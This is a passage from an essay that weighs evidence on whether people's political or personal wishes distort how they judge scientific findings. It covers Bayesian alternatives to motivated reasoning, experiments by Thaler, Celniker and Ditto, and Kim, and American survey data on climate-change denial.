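At least one of these results must be wrong. If the patient has AL1 or HY1, the chance of getting this pair of results is 70% times 10%, or 7%. If he has AL2 or HY2, both results are wrong, and the chance is 1%. The doctor can therefore mostly ignore AL2 and HY2 and ask whether AL1 or HY1 is more common.

The participants had seen charts of how common each disease was. One group's chart showed that HY1 was much more common than AL1, and the other group's showed the reverse. A perfect reasoner in the first group would lower the probability of an AL disease from 35% to 17%, while one in the second group would raise it from 65% to 83%.

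Nobody has a reason to prefer one invented disease to another, so any polarisation is unlikely to come from wishful thinking. In the experiment, 44.8% of participants became more confident of their original opinion, compared with 30.5% of a control group whose test results did not distinguish between the variants. But the average change in confidence was almost the same in both groups, so people polarised much less than perfect reasoners would have. Gelpí and colleagues found that a model limited to two possibilities at a time fitted the answers best.

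Disputes about science can have the same structure, because people often hold a belief about the facts together with a belief about the scientists. A favourable vaccine study fits the view that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest. It also fits the view that vaccines are dangerous and scientists fake their data to hide this. Polarisation is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning even where it occurs, and before-and-after measurements suggest that it is uncommon.

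### Kahan's definition of politically motivated reasoning

Kahan identifies a bias by what determines a person's likelihood ratio. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, he defines politically motivated reasoning as setting the ratio according to one's political identity. A person unconsciously gives evidence more weight if accepting it would keep her beliefs in line with her group's.

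This differs from confirmation bias, in which the prior belief determines the ratio, but the two are easy to confuse. The tractor dealer probably shares her neighbours' view of global warming and may dismiss a report that contradicts it. On Kahan's account, her loyalty to her neighbours produced both the belief and her reaction to the report, so the two go together although neither causes the other.

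Kahan points to two kinds of experiment that should show the difference. One changes what a finding means for a group without changing anyone's prior belief. He and his colleagues found that people who favour free markets rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter limits. The other uses a subject that people know nothing about, such as the risks of nanotechnology. Participants had no existing opinion to confirm, yet they divided along political lines once they had some information.

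Both results are evidence against simple confirmation bias, but they are weaker evidence against the broader objection, because people have other prior beliefs. A free-market supporter may trust an author more for mentioning geoengineering, because the author is evidently not just arguing for regulation. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology still has opinions about industry and about the people who warn of its dangers.

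Kahan himself accepts that a widening gap between two parties proves nothing. He imagines six people reading a study that is three times as likely to appear if humans are causing climate change as if they are not:

| Reader | Party | Probability before | Ratio used | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 3 | 86% |
| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 3 | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 3 | 60% |
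| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 1 | 67% |

Ron and Rose had already read the study and given it a ratio of 3, so they are right not to count it twice. Nobody weighs the evidence according to party, but the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grows from 38 to about 55 percentage points. Daphne crosses the halfway mark and Rita does not, so a survey that asked only whether people believed in human-caused climate change would also find the parties further apart.

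To avoid these problems, Kahan recommends showing everyone the same evidence and varying only which side it favours. He and his colleagues did this with a film of a protest. They told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. Viewers with opposing values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and which viewers saw this behaviour depended on the cause they had been told the protest was for.

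Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise this kind of design. As Williams explains their argument, changing the label changes both what viewers want to be true and what they expect. A viewer who already thinks that people on her side behave better has some reason to interpret an ambiguous shove in their favour. Random assignment of the label doesn't remove the problem, because researchers can't randomly assign the viewer's opinion of the people it describes.

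*Bayesian or biased?*, by the same team, lists further weaknesses in experiments on political bias. These experiments tend to ignore people's more specific prior beliefs, and they seldom compare participants with an unbiased standard. They also tend to measure what people think of the evidence when they should measure what people believe after seeing it. The bee calculation shows why this last point matters, and the point also applies to Kahan's own experiment on climate scientists. He treated participants' ratings of a scientist's expertise as a sign of the likelihood ratio they gave his opinion, but believers and sceptics can give the same ratio and still rate the scientist differently.

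Some errors involve neither wishful thinking nor careful updating. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even when hardly anyone has a stake in that conclusion, as with "Roses are living things" or "Mice are insects". Psychologists call this belief bias. It could explain why partisans misread a table about gun control, even if they aren't motivated to reach a particular answer.

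### The evidence on climate opinion

Druckman and McGrath apply the objection to climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. In their model, a person has a best guess about some quantity and a degree of confidence in it. When she reads a report, she moves part of the way towards its figure:

new guess = old guess + w × (report's figure − old guess)

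The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger the more a person trusts the report compared with her own guess. Suppose two people think that humans have caused 20% of recent warming, and they read a report that puts the figure at 100%. If one trusts the report as much as her own guess, her w is 0.5 and she moves to 60%. The other could be trying just as hard to be accurate but barely trust the report, so that his w is 0.05 and he moves to 24%.

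Druckman and McGrath then go through studies that other researchers had taken as evidence of motivated reasoning, and find an alternative explanation for each:

- Between 2010 and 2014 Democrats came to support more action on climate change and Republicans less. But each party's supporters could have been hearing different news and following politicians they trusted.
- A message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans but had no effect on knowledgeable Republicans. They may simply have had little confidence in climate scientists.
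- Of eight messages urging Republicans to support government action on climate change, none increased their support and three reduced it. The readers may have thought that the messages were meant for people with opposing interests, as in the observer effect.

The third explanation seems the least convincing. The messages came from a former congressman, whom the researchers described as a Republican in some versions and a Democrat in others. It is harder to see why Republicans would do the opposite of what a fellow Republican recommends.

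Druckman and McGrath argue that there is little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning about climate change; they do not claim it is rare. To establish it, they say, researchers must show that a person has a directional goal and that the goal affects how she handles the information. Whether people reason this way affects how to persuade them. A person who wants the truth but distrusts climate scientists might listen to a religious leader, or anyone else she finds credible. But if she is protecting a conclusion, she will find fault with that messenger too, unless the message stops being a threat or she gains a stronger reason to be accurate.

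Druckman and McGrath have a stricter idea of accuracy than some other critics. They allow an accurate reader to judge a report by her opinion of its source, but not by her existing beliefs about the claim. Williams allows her to use both when she is unsure how reliable the source is. The bee example largely reconciles the two views. The readers' beliefs about the pesticide affected their opinion of the laboratory, but not the weight they gave to its report.

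### Motivated, irrational and false

Whether a belief is true, whether the reasoning behind it was rational and whether a wish influenced that reasoning are separate questions. A person can reject a sound finding without reasoning badly, and can reason badly without a motive, though people often assume otherwise.

In one study that Druckman and McGrath discuss, a video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to think that scientists agree about global warming. The viewers were open to new information, and it misled them. Other studies find that people believe more firmly in climate change on unusually warm days. Their beliefs move closer to the truth, apparently without a political motive, but one warm day is poor evidence about the climate. A wind-turbine salesman might accept climate science because it is good for business, and his belief would be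 true even though it was motivated.

"Rational" also has two meanings here. A belief is epistemically rational if it follows the evidence, and an action is instrumentally rational if it serves a person's goals. Kahan (2016) means the instrumental sense when he calls politically motivated reasoning rational in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*. The tractor dealer, for example, has good reason to agree with her neighbours. Such reasoning still leads people away from the truth when their group is wrong.

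Critics of motivated reasoning therefore don't have to show that people are perfect Bayesians. Williams points out that people make many mistakes through haste or limited ability. When people in an experiment depart from Bayes' rule, the cause may have nothing to do with what they want.

### Could the distrust itself be motivated?

The second parent reasoned soundly from her belief that the academy approves everything, but she may have adopted that belief because she wanted to. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defends the motivated reasoning explanation in this way. He accepts that people in these experiments may just be applying their prior beliefs, but suggests that they often acquired those beliefs because they wanted to hold them.

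*The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) offers a formal model of how people could come to reject sound evidence. In the model, people want to be accurate about everything, but they also want a few core beliefs to be true. To keep a core belief plausible, they may distort related beliefs that they have no other reason to distort. For example, a smoker who wants to think that cigarettes are harmless has no particular wish to distrust the health ministry. But the ministry keeps announcing that cigarettes kill, and he can keep his belief more easily if he decides that the ministry exaggerates.

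Years later the ministry announces that a vaccine is safe. The smoker has no stake in the vaccine. His only bias is his low opinion of the ministry, which leads him to ignore the announcement. Researchers running an experiment on vaccines would correctly conclude that his prior beliefs explained his reaction, but they would not detect the wish that had produced those beliefs.

This is plausible, but the problem of observational equivalence also applies to how people come to distrust a source. The sceptic in the bee example came to distrust a laboratory because it contradicted her, even though she had no preferred conclusion. Williams says Stanovich's suggestion may be true, but the experiments don't show where people's prior beliefs came from. To find out, researchers would need to observe people while they were forming their opinion of the source.

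### Does the objection explain too much?

A critic who can invent a suitable prior belief for every result never has to admit that a motive was involved, but Bayes' rule does exclude some patterns of response. The third parent took the academy's announcement as a sign of danger, so he must treat silence as a sign of safety. On his figures, the academy would stay silent 70% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 10% of the time if it were not, so silence would raise his probability that the vaccine is safe from 50% to about 88%. If he would also have taken silence as proof of a cover-up, no set of likelihood ratios could make his reactions consistent.

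An experiment that shows each person only one message cannot detect this in an individual. Researchers could compare randomly assigned groups, but if both messages pushed people the same way, the cause could still be an unmotivated error. Williams therefore argues that a theory must do more than fit the data. He would also judge it by its simplicity, its agreement with the rest of psychology and the new results it predicts. Motivated reasoning needs a more definite theory before it can be judged this way. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, similarly complains that most theories of motivated reasoning are only verbal, and proposes a computational model.

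Williams's own theory is that people who identify with a party want it to gain power and status, so they unconsciously reason like its press secretary. A press secretary rarely makes things up, because journalists would catch her. Instead, she selects and presents facts to make her employer look good. If the theory is right, partisans will accept clear evidence but interpret it in their party's favour.

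Williams cites a study from the Iraq war in which Democratic and Republican voters came to agree on how many American soldiers had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. They still disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high and why there were no weapons to find. Partisans also exaggerate dangers that their party promises to deal with, such as crime, though they would presumably prefer to be safe. This is hard to explain if people believe whatever is comforting, but it makes sense if they are advocates for their party, because a frightening problem helps their case. Williams also asks why people who only want the truth would rely on obviously slanted news, and adds that sports fans and nations in conflict show similar biases.

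Critics can answer some of these points. A voter who trusted the president had some reason to think that the weapons had existed and that someone had moved them. People may also choose slanted news because they think the other side's news is worse. Williams's account is simpler because it needs one assumption where the critics need several, and Kunda made the same argument from simplicity in 1990. But he admits that one finding does not fit his account well. Partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side, although an advocate ought to want to know what her opponents will say.

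The theory also applies mainly to the minority of people who follow politics closely, since Williams doubts that most citizens have settled opinions on most political questions. It could explain why a party activist rejects climate science, but it is less able to explain why a parent with no party to defend worries about a vaccine. But the theory also predicts that if researchers randomly assign a person a side to argue for, her beliefs should shift towards that side. Several experiments have found this shift, which prior beliefs cannot easily explain.

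## Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

Ditto and colleagues found partisan bias across 51 experiments, but that bias could come from either wishes or prior beliefs, so more of these older experiments would not help much to separate the two. Telling a student to argue for one side of a debate does separate them, because it gives the student a reason to want that side to be right but no evidence that it is. Researchers have since found other ways to do this.

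### A message that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) made people's prior beliefs irrelevant by fitting each message to its reader. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans a series of questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median guess, a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

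They then saw a message saying either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants did not know which source it came from and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and the message reads "greater than". True News would send that message if the real rate is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the real rate is below 60. She gives each possibility a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should trust the source as much as she did before. The ratio would still be 1 if she had guessed 90, because the message would then have been about 90.

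The experiment depends on using each participant's own median. If Thaler had told everyone that the answer was greater than 54, a participant who was already 80% sure of this should have used a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, and trusted the source more even without a motive.

Thaler expected Republicans to want the rate to have risen under Obama and Democrats to want the opposite. His equation for such a person is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with one term added for the wish:

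logit(trust after) = logit(trust before) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m₁ − m₀)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The term m₁ measures how attractive it is to believe that the message came from True News, m₀ measures the same for Fake News, and φ measures how much these attractions sway the person. If φ is zero, the equation reduces to Bayes' rule.

In this experiment the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0. If the Republican starts at 50%, the first term is also 0, and only the motive term remains. If that term is 0.5, her odds are e to the power 0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.65 would have had the same effect. For an unwelcome message, the motive term would be −0.5 and her trust would fall to 38%.

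Participants who preferred one party trusted welcome messages 9.1 percentage points more than unwelcome ones, with a margin of error just over one point. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including the scientific consensus on climate change. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler estimated a gap of about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party and about 14 for those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. He repeated the experiment a year later and got the same main results.

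Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. They may have liked the false messages better. If a Republican guessed too high, for example, a True News message would say that the rate was lower, and a Fake News message would say that it was higher still. The difference remained after Thaler controlled for which party a message favored, but it did not appear on neutral topics. He suggests that participants' original errors came partly from earlier motivated reasoning. This bears only indirectly on Stanovich's suggestion that people acquire some of their prior beliefs because they want to hold them, since Thaler did not observe those beliefs forming.

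### Could the guesses have been wrong?

The most serious objection is that participants' guesses may not be their true medians. Unbiased people would show a gap of 9.1 points if they thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess. That is close to the 50% a true median implies, and many people must find medians confusing.

Ordinary confusion, however, would not favour one party. Thaler got similar results from people whose guesses lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower limits they had given, which suggests their beliefs were not skewed to one side. The neutral questions did not show the same pattern as the political ones, although they should have if people were pulling their guesses towards the average answer.

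A more serious possibility is that people guess hastily, then reconsider when they see the question again and settle on a more partisan figure. Thaler found that participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8), which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Thaler let half the participants guess again after the message. They moved towards their party's preferred answer more often than away from it, and away from the average guess more often than towards it, so an uninformative message had made opinions slightly more polarised. A wish to show support for their party does not easily explain this shift, because participants could have shown it in their first guess and would then have had no reason to go further.

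### Good news about other people

The same method can show which wishes affect reasoning. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) asked more than 1,500 people about topics such as infant mortality, global poverty and the five-year survival rate of children with a form of leukaemia. Almost anyone would be happier to hear that the survival rate is high.

Participants nevertheless trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In one of the same experiments, their trust was 5.3 points higher for news that suited their party and 8.5 points higher for news that they had done better than expected on the questions. So the method does not just detect a preference for good news. Wishes seem to distort people's judgement only when they have a personal or political stake.

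This fits Williams's comparison of partisans with press secretaries better than it fits the idea that people believe whatever is comforting. It also weakens a common explanation of climate denial, that the subject is too depressing to accept. The cases differ somewhat, though, because a warming climate could harm the person answering, and other people's illnesses do not.

### Rating the method before seeing the result

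Thaler's design works for claims about numbers, but people who reject science are usually responding to a study or a report of one. To test how people judge research, Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, borrowed an idea from orchestras that audition players behind a screen. In four studies with 4,010 participants, they randomly assigned people to rate a study's methods either before or after learning its result. People who have not seen the result cannot be influenced by it, so the blind ratings show what people with a given set of opinions think of the methods alone.

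In one study in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), participants read about research finding that the death penalty reduces murder rates. Participants in another read a summary of a real experiment that found that trigger warnings do not reduce people's anxiety before they see something distressing.

Suppose opponents of the death penalty rate the first study's methods 6 out of 10 without knowing its result, and similar opponents who know the result rate them 5. The one-point difference is the effect of knowing the result. Even if opponents had a good reason to dislike comparisons between states, and so rated the methods only 4 without knowing the result, the test would still work, because it compares opponents with other opponents. The 1979 experiment on the death penalty had no blind ratings to use as a benchmark.

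In all four studies, people's existing opinions affected their ratings more when they knew the result. They mainly marked down unwelcome research, and there was less evidence that they marked up welcome research. This fits Ditto's older account, in which people look for faults in what they dislike. It fits less well with the survey in which people with strong moral convictions gave especially high ratings to experts on their own side.

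To find out what drove the bias, Celniker and Ditto measured beforehand how much participants supported the death penalty, for example, and how well they thought it worked. Even among people equally confident that it deters murder, support affected how they rated the same research once they knew its findings. Among people who supported it equally, ratings also depended on how well they expected it to work.

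It is harder to say how much of the bias comes from preferences and how much from prior beliefs, because the two effects were, in Celniker's words, "highly intertwined". People who support a policy usually think it works. Suppose preferences alone could explain 7 points of a 10-point bias, prior beliefs alone could also explain 7, and the two together explain all 10. Then 3 points are due only to preferences and 3 only to beliefs, but the other 4 could be attributed to either. Any single figure for the share due to wishes would depend on how one divided those 4 points.

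Celniker and Ditto count both effects as politically motivated reasoning. Under the definition used here, only the effect of preferences counts, and part of that effect could still come from differences in beliefs that the questions didn't measure.

The example of the pesticide and the bees showed that a fair reader can think less of an unknown laboratory after a surprising result. Celniker replies that a surprising result cannot justify changing one's mind about something specific, such as whether the sample was large enough. This is convincing when the paper reports the relevant facts, since a study of eighty patients has the same sample size whatever its result. It is less convincing for a general judgment of the researchers' competence.

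### Team Spain and Team Greece

A measure of prior beliefs can always miss something. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski avoided this problem by creating groups that had no reason to differ in their beliefs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a bogus personality test, like the quizzes on entertainment websites, and were told that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

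The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple count of right answers mixes together. Truth sensitivity is how well a person can tell true statements from false ones. An acceptance threshold is how plausible a statement has to seem before she calls it true. These invented figures for a member of Team Spain show the difference:

| Statements | Accepted when true | Accepted when false |
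|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Spain | 80% | 40% |
| Favourable to Greece | 60% | 20% |

Truth sensitivity is calculated by converting each percentage to a position on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. In the top row, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25, a difference of 1.09. In the bottom row, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84, also a difference of 1.09. She is equally good at telling true claims from false ones for both countries, but she accepts more claims that favour Spain, whether true or false, because her threshold for accepting them is lower.

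Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, reported two experiments with 1,411 American adults. Participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

Prior beliefs could explain such a difference between real Democrats and Republicans, but random assignment rules out that explanation here, much as it did in Kunda's history quiz.

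The personality test may have reintroduced a little information. A participant who thinks well of herself and learns that she is a Team Spain sort of person might infer that Spain tends to do well. That inference would be weak and have little bearing on Nobel prizes, but people do rely on weak inferences when they are guessing.

A bigger question is whether people believed their answers. Someone who has just joined Team Spain, and has no idea which country has more laureates, may say "Spain" in the spirit of a game. She would be favouring her team without having persuaded herself of anything. Still, it is striking that a loyalty only a few minutes old can have any effect, when real political loyalties last for decades.

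### Learning to trust the other side

If people mainly want to protect their group, they should keep trusting its members even when those members prove unreliable. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) describes three experiments that tested this prediction. Participants repeatedly received messages from sources on their own political side or the other, and could learn from feedback which sources were reliable.

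At first, participants relied more on sources from their own side, especially if they felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other. As they received more feedback, this bias shrank and sometimes reversed. Supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources were accurate. Their learning did not depend on whether the messages were political or neutral, or on whether they earned money for being right.

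A person with no directional goal could behave this way. Suppose she starts by treating her own side's source as if she had already seen it give 8 right answers out of 10, and the other side's source as if she had seen it give 5 out of 10. Over the next 20 rounds, her side's source is right 10 times and the other is right 16 times. Adding the new results to the old gives 18 out of 30 (60%) for her own side and 21 out of 30 (70%) for the other, so counting alone is enough to remove her initial partisan bias.

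These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans always defend their side. They conflict less with Thaler's findings, because his participants learned the correct answers only at the end. They also fit Kunda's theory, because it is difficult to defend a source after seeing it be wrong ten times out of twenty.

People seldom get feedback that good in scientific disputes. Someone who doubts a forecast about sea levels in 2080 will not find out for decades whether they were right. In the same experiments, people learned less well when they were more uncertain about how reliable the sources were. *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions* likewise reports that the strength of the evidence about a source affected how fast people learned, while the source's party did not. So distrust that began as a mistaken prior belief might last a lifetime without any motive to sustain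 it, because nothing tests it.

### Evidence in a hostile setting

Hostility between the parties may trigger motivated reasoning. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, ran two experiments on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law often called Obamacare. He limited them to the law's effect on costs, a subject that Democrats and Republicans considered about equally important, so that neither side could dismiss the information as irrelevant.

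In the first experiment, 1,514 people read strong or weak evidence for or against the law, or an unrelated text. Members of both parties moved toward the side their evidence supported. Strong evidence moved them further than weak evidence, but weak evidence did not make them more partisan, which would be surprising if people needed only an excuse to reject what they dislike. On average, the messages narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the effects had faded 80 days later, and people did not hold on to welcome information longer than unwelcome information.

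In the second experiment, Kim randomly assigned some of the 4,506 participants to write about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others to write about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. The second task widened the difference in warmth towards the two parties by 6 or 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale, roughly half the increase in the United States over three decades. Everyone then read an unrelated text, a civil version of evidence about the law, or a version that added insults such as "idiotic".

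Kim counted the setting as calm if people had criticised their own party and read a civil message, and as hostile otherwise. The messages moved people's attitudes towards the evidence by these amounts, again on a 100-point scale:

| | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome evidence | 6 points | 3 points |
| Welcome evidence | 4 points | 7 points |

In the calm setting, the changes were close to what Kim's simulation of unbiased Bayesian readers predicted. In the hostile setting, they did not fit the simulation, and the parties ended further apart than if they had read nothing about the law. This difference may explain why earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether evidence polarises people, since some used deliberately provocative arguments.

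The insults provide weaker evidence than the writing task, because they also give readers a reason to distrust the author. The writing task came before people saw the evidence about the law and gave them no information about that evidence. Republicans who had criticised their own party in the task moved 6 points towards the law after reading a civil message in its favour, while those who had criticised the Democrats did not move after reading the same message. The writing alone did not change what people said about the law, so it seems to have worked by changing how they responded to the evidence.

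But it may also have changed what they were thinking about. Somebody who has just listed her reasons for disliking the Democrats has those reasons fresh in mind, and some of them may be grounds for doubting a claim that helps the Democrats. She could then doubt the claim because of what she had just recalled, without wanting it to be false. Kunda had the same worry about her own experiments.

Kim points out that most survey experiments present evidence in a calm setting. They may therefore be a better guide to how evidence could affect people under good conditions than to how it affects them on television or social media, where it often comes with an insult.

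### Cheap answers

Most participants in these studies lost nothing by giving a biased answer, and partisans are known to say things in surveys that they do not believe. Paying people to be accurate has often reduced partisan differences considerably. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) argued in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* that earlier studies used familiar statistics and debunked headlines, about which people may privately know the truth. In three studies, they asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives about political statements that were new to them, and payment did not remove the bias.

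That suggests people were sincere, but not that their answers were motivated, since they could have judged each new claim by their other beliefs.

Payments in such experiments are also tiny. Thaler scored each estimate on a 100-point scale that rewarded honesty, and the points raised a participant's chance of a $10 bonus. A person who said 54.5% when the right answer was 50% would lose about a fifth of a point on average, which few people would notice, let alone try harder to avoid.

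The low stakes in these experiments are realistic for some kinds of science rejection. The tractor dealer's opinion of climate science affects her life about as little as a survey answer would. The mother of an unvaccinated child has a strong reason to be accurate, because her child may catch measles if she is wrong, and no participant in these experiments had that much at stake.

It is also unclear which wish the political experiments detect. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that in a country with two main parties, party loyalty and political values are so closely linked that researchers can hardly tell whether a person is protecting her group or defending a principle. Countries with many parties would allow a better test.

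These experiments are also limited by their topics. Trivia about Spain, the cost of a health law and the deterrent effect of executions are not established scientific findings. Thaler's question about the consensus on climate change comes closest, but his message told people only that their guess was too high or too low, so they did not have to reject any evidence.

The size of Thaler's effect suggests what would happen if they did. His average gap of 9.1 points corresponds to a motive term of about 0.18, or a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The coffee drinker who read a study with a ratio of 8 should have moved from 20% to 67%. With an average wish to reject the study's conclusion, she would have reached 62.5%. To cancel the study completely, her motive term would have to be about 2.1, more than eleven times the average. A bias as small as Thaler's could sway an undecided person, but a large body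 of consistent research would soon outweigh it.

The wish to keep believing that coffee is safe, or that one was right to refuse a vaccine, may be much stronger than the wish to think that crime fell under a favourite president. The effect of a wish could also build up over repeated messages. If the same wish shifted a person's belief slightly with each of ten inconclusive messages, someone who began at even odds would end at about 6 to 1 in favour of what they wished. Thaler sent each participant only one message on each subject, so his experiment cannot show whether this happens.

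## Climate change denial

About a third of Americans reject the finding that human activity is causing most of the recent climate warming. This share varies less across four surveys from early 2026 than the share who accept the finding. The surveys are Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans think they will see catastrophic impacts* (2026), the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), and Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026).

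| Survey | Humans are the cause | Nature or something else is the cause | There is no warming or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 64% | 33% | no figure |
| YouGov, February | 59% | 22% | 6% |
| Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, April | 59% | 27% | 7% |
| Pew Research Center, March | 48% | 22% | 12% |

Acceptance ranges from 48% to 64%, but the last two columns total 28% to 34% in every survey. The wording of the question therefore seems to matter mainly for people without a firm view. Pew found that 17% were not sure, and some of them would probably have blamed human activity if pressed to choose. The National Center for Science Education's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) explains that the Yale survey asked people to assume that warming was happening before naming its cause. Even so, 7% replied that it was not happening.

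Americans' politics strongly predict whether they blame human activity for climate change. Pew Research Center found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans did, counting people who lean towards each party. Gallup's figures were 90% and 28%, compared with 72% and 52% in 2001, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 62. Human psychology can't have changed much in 25 years, so any explanation of the wider gap has to include something that did change, such as what each side was hearing about the climate.

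Education is associated with acceptance of human-caused climate change only among Democrats, much as scientific literacy was among egalitarian communitarians in Kahan's 2012 survey. Pew found that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity for climate change, compared with 63% of those with a high school education or less. Among Republicans, the figure was about 20% at every level of education. Highly educated Republicans were more likely than others to name natural patterns as the cause.

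About 40% of Republicans under 30 blamed human activity for climate change, compared with only 8% of those aged 65 or over. Party loyalty can't easily explain such a large difference, unless young Republicans gain less standing among their friends by doubting climate science than older ones do. They may also have learned more about the subject at school.

### How the political link varies by country

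Comparable figures from other countries are older. In a New Zealand survey described in *Psychology of Climate Change Beliefs*, 10% were complete sceptics and 7% thought the climate was changing for other reasons. That is about half the American share, although another 30% were undecided. *Climate scepticism in Australia and in international perspective* describes deep political divisions in Australia, where relatively few people reject climate change outright.

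Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. These are some of the average correlations they found with belief in climate change:

| Characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Thinking that nature is fragile and needs protection | 0.49 |
| Trust in scientists | 0.37 |
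| Thinking that scientists agree | 0.35 |
| Intending to vote for a more liberal party | 0.30 |
| Support for free markets | −0.30 |
| Knowledge of relevant facts | 0.25 |
| Describing oneself as liberal | 0.15 |
| Education | 0.12 |
| Experience of extreme weather | 0.05 |

Hornsey and colleagues concluded that people search for, remember and absorb evidence in ways that suit their political loyalties. The correlations fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because they don't measure how people handled evidence. Trust in scientists also correlates more strongly with belief in climate change than party does, and Druckman and McGrath pointed out that distrust need not involve a directional goal.

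Hornsey and colleagues also inferred that belief in climate change follows party more closely than ideology, because the figure for party (0.30) was higher than the figure for ideology (0.15). But the party figure comes only from American and Australian polls, while the ideology figure comes from American polls and a survey of 32 countries. Party may look more important only because the researchers measured it in two countries where climate change is unusually partisan.

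*Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) later compared 25 countries and found that the links between ideology and climate scepticism were stronger and more consistent in the United States than in the other 24. In the earlier analysis, however, support for free markets was more closely tied to disbelief in climate change in studies from outside the United States than in US studies.

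Conservatives in many other countries reject climate science less often than American conservatives do. This counts against the idea that conservatism by itself makes people want the science to be false, but not against motivated reasoning as such. Kahan's theory, for instance, predicts bias only where a belief has become a sign of group loyalty, which could happen in one country and not in another. But then a general human tendency cannot explain why Americans are so divided over climate in particular. An explanation would also have to show how the belief became a sign of loyalty, and the same local history could have divided people without any motivated reasoning, by giving them different information.

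### Dislike of the remedy

A man who hates taxes might doubt that the planet is warming because he expects warming to lead to a new tax. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people deny problems when they dislike the usual solutions. This differs from group loyalty, since he could have the same doubt even if he had never met anyone who shared his politics.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and evaluated a policy for dealing with it. For some participants the policy relied on a carbon tax or other regulation, and for others on the free market, for example through new green technology. Only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought that temperatures would rise by at least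 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

A tax is not evidence about how much the planet will warm, and both groups of Republicans should have had much the same prior beliefs about the climate. But as in the geoengineering experiment, the remedy could have changed what they thought of the author. A Republican may suspect that someone who pairs a forecast with a tax has exaggerated the forecast to justify the tax.

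The forecast was also a strict test of belief in climate change, because someone who expected 2 degrees of warming, all caused by humans, would have counted as disagreeing. Even when the proposed remedy was one they liked, 45% of Republicans did not accept the forecast, so dislike of regulation explains at most part of their disagreement.

Campbell and Kay's experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans read each version, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points. However, the effect also appeared on other subjects, including air pollution, and among liberals. According to *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), liberals were much more worried about violence by intruders when they read that gun control would reduce it than when they read that gun control would increase it.

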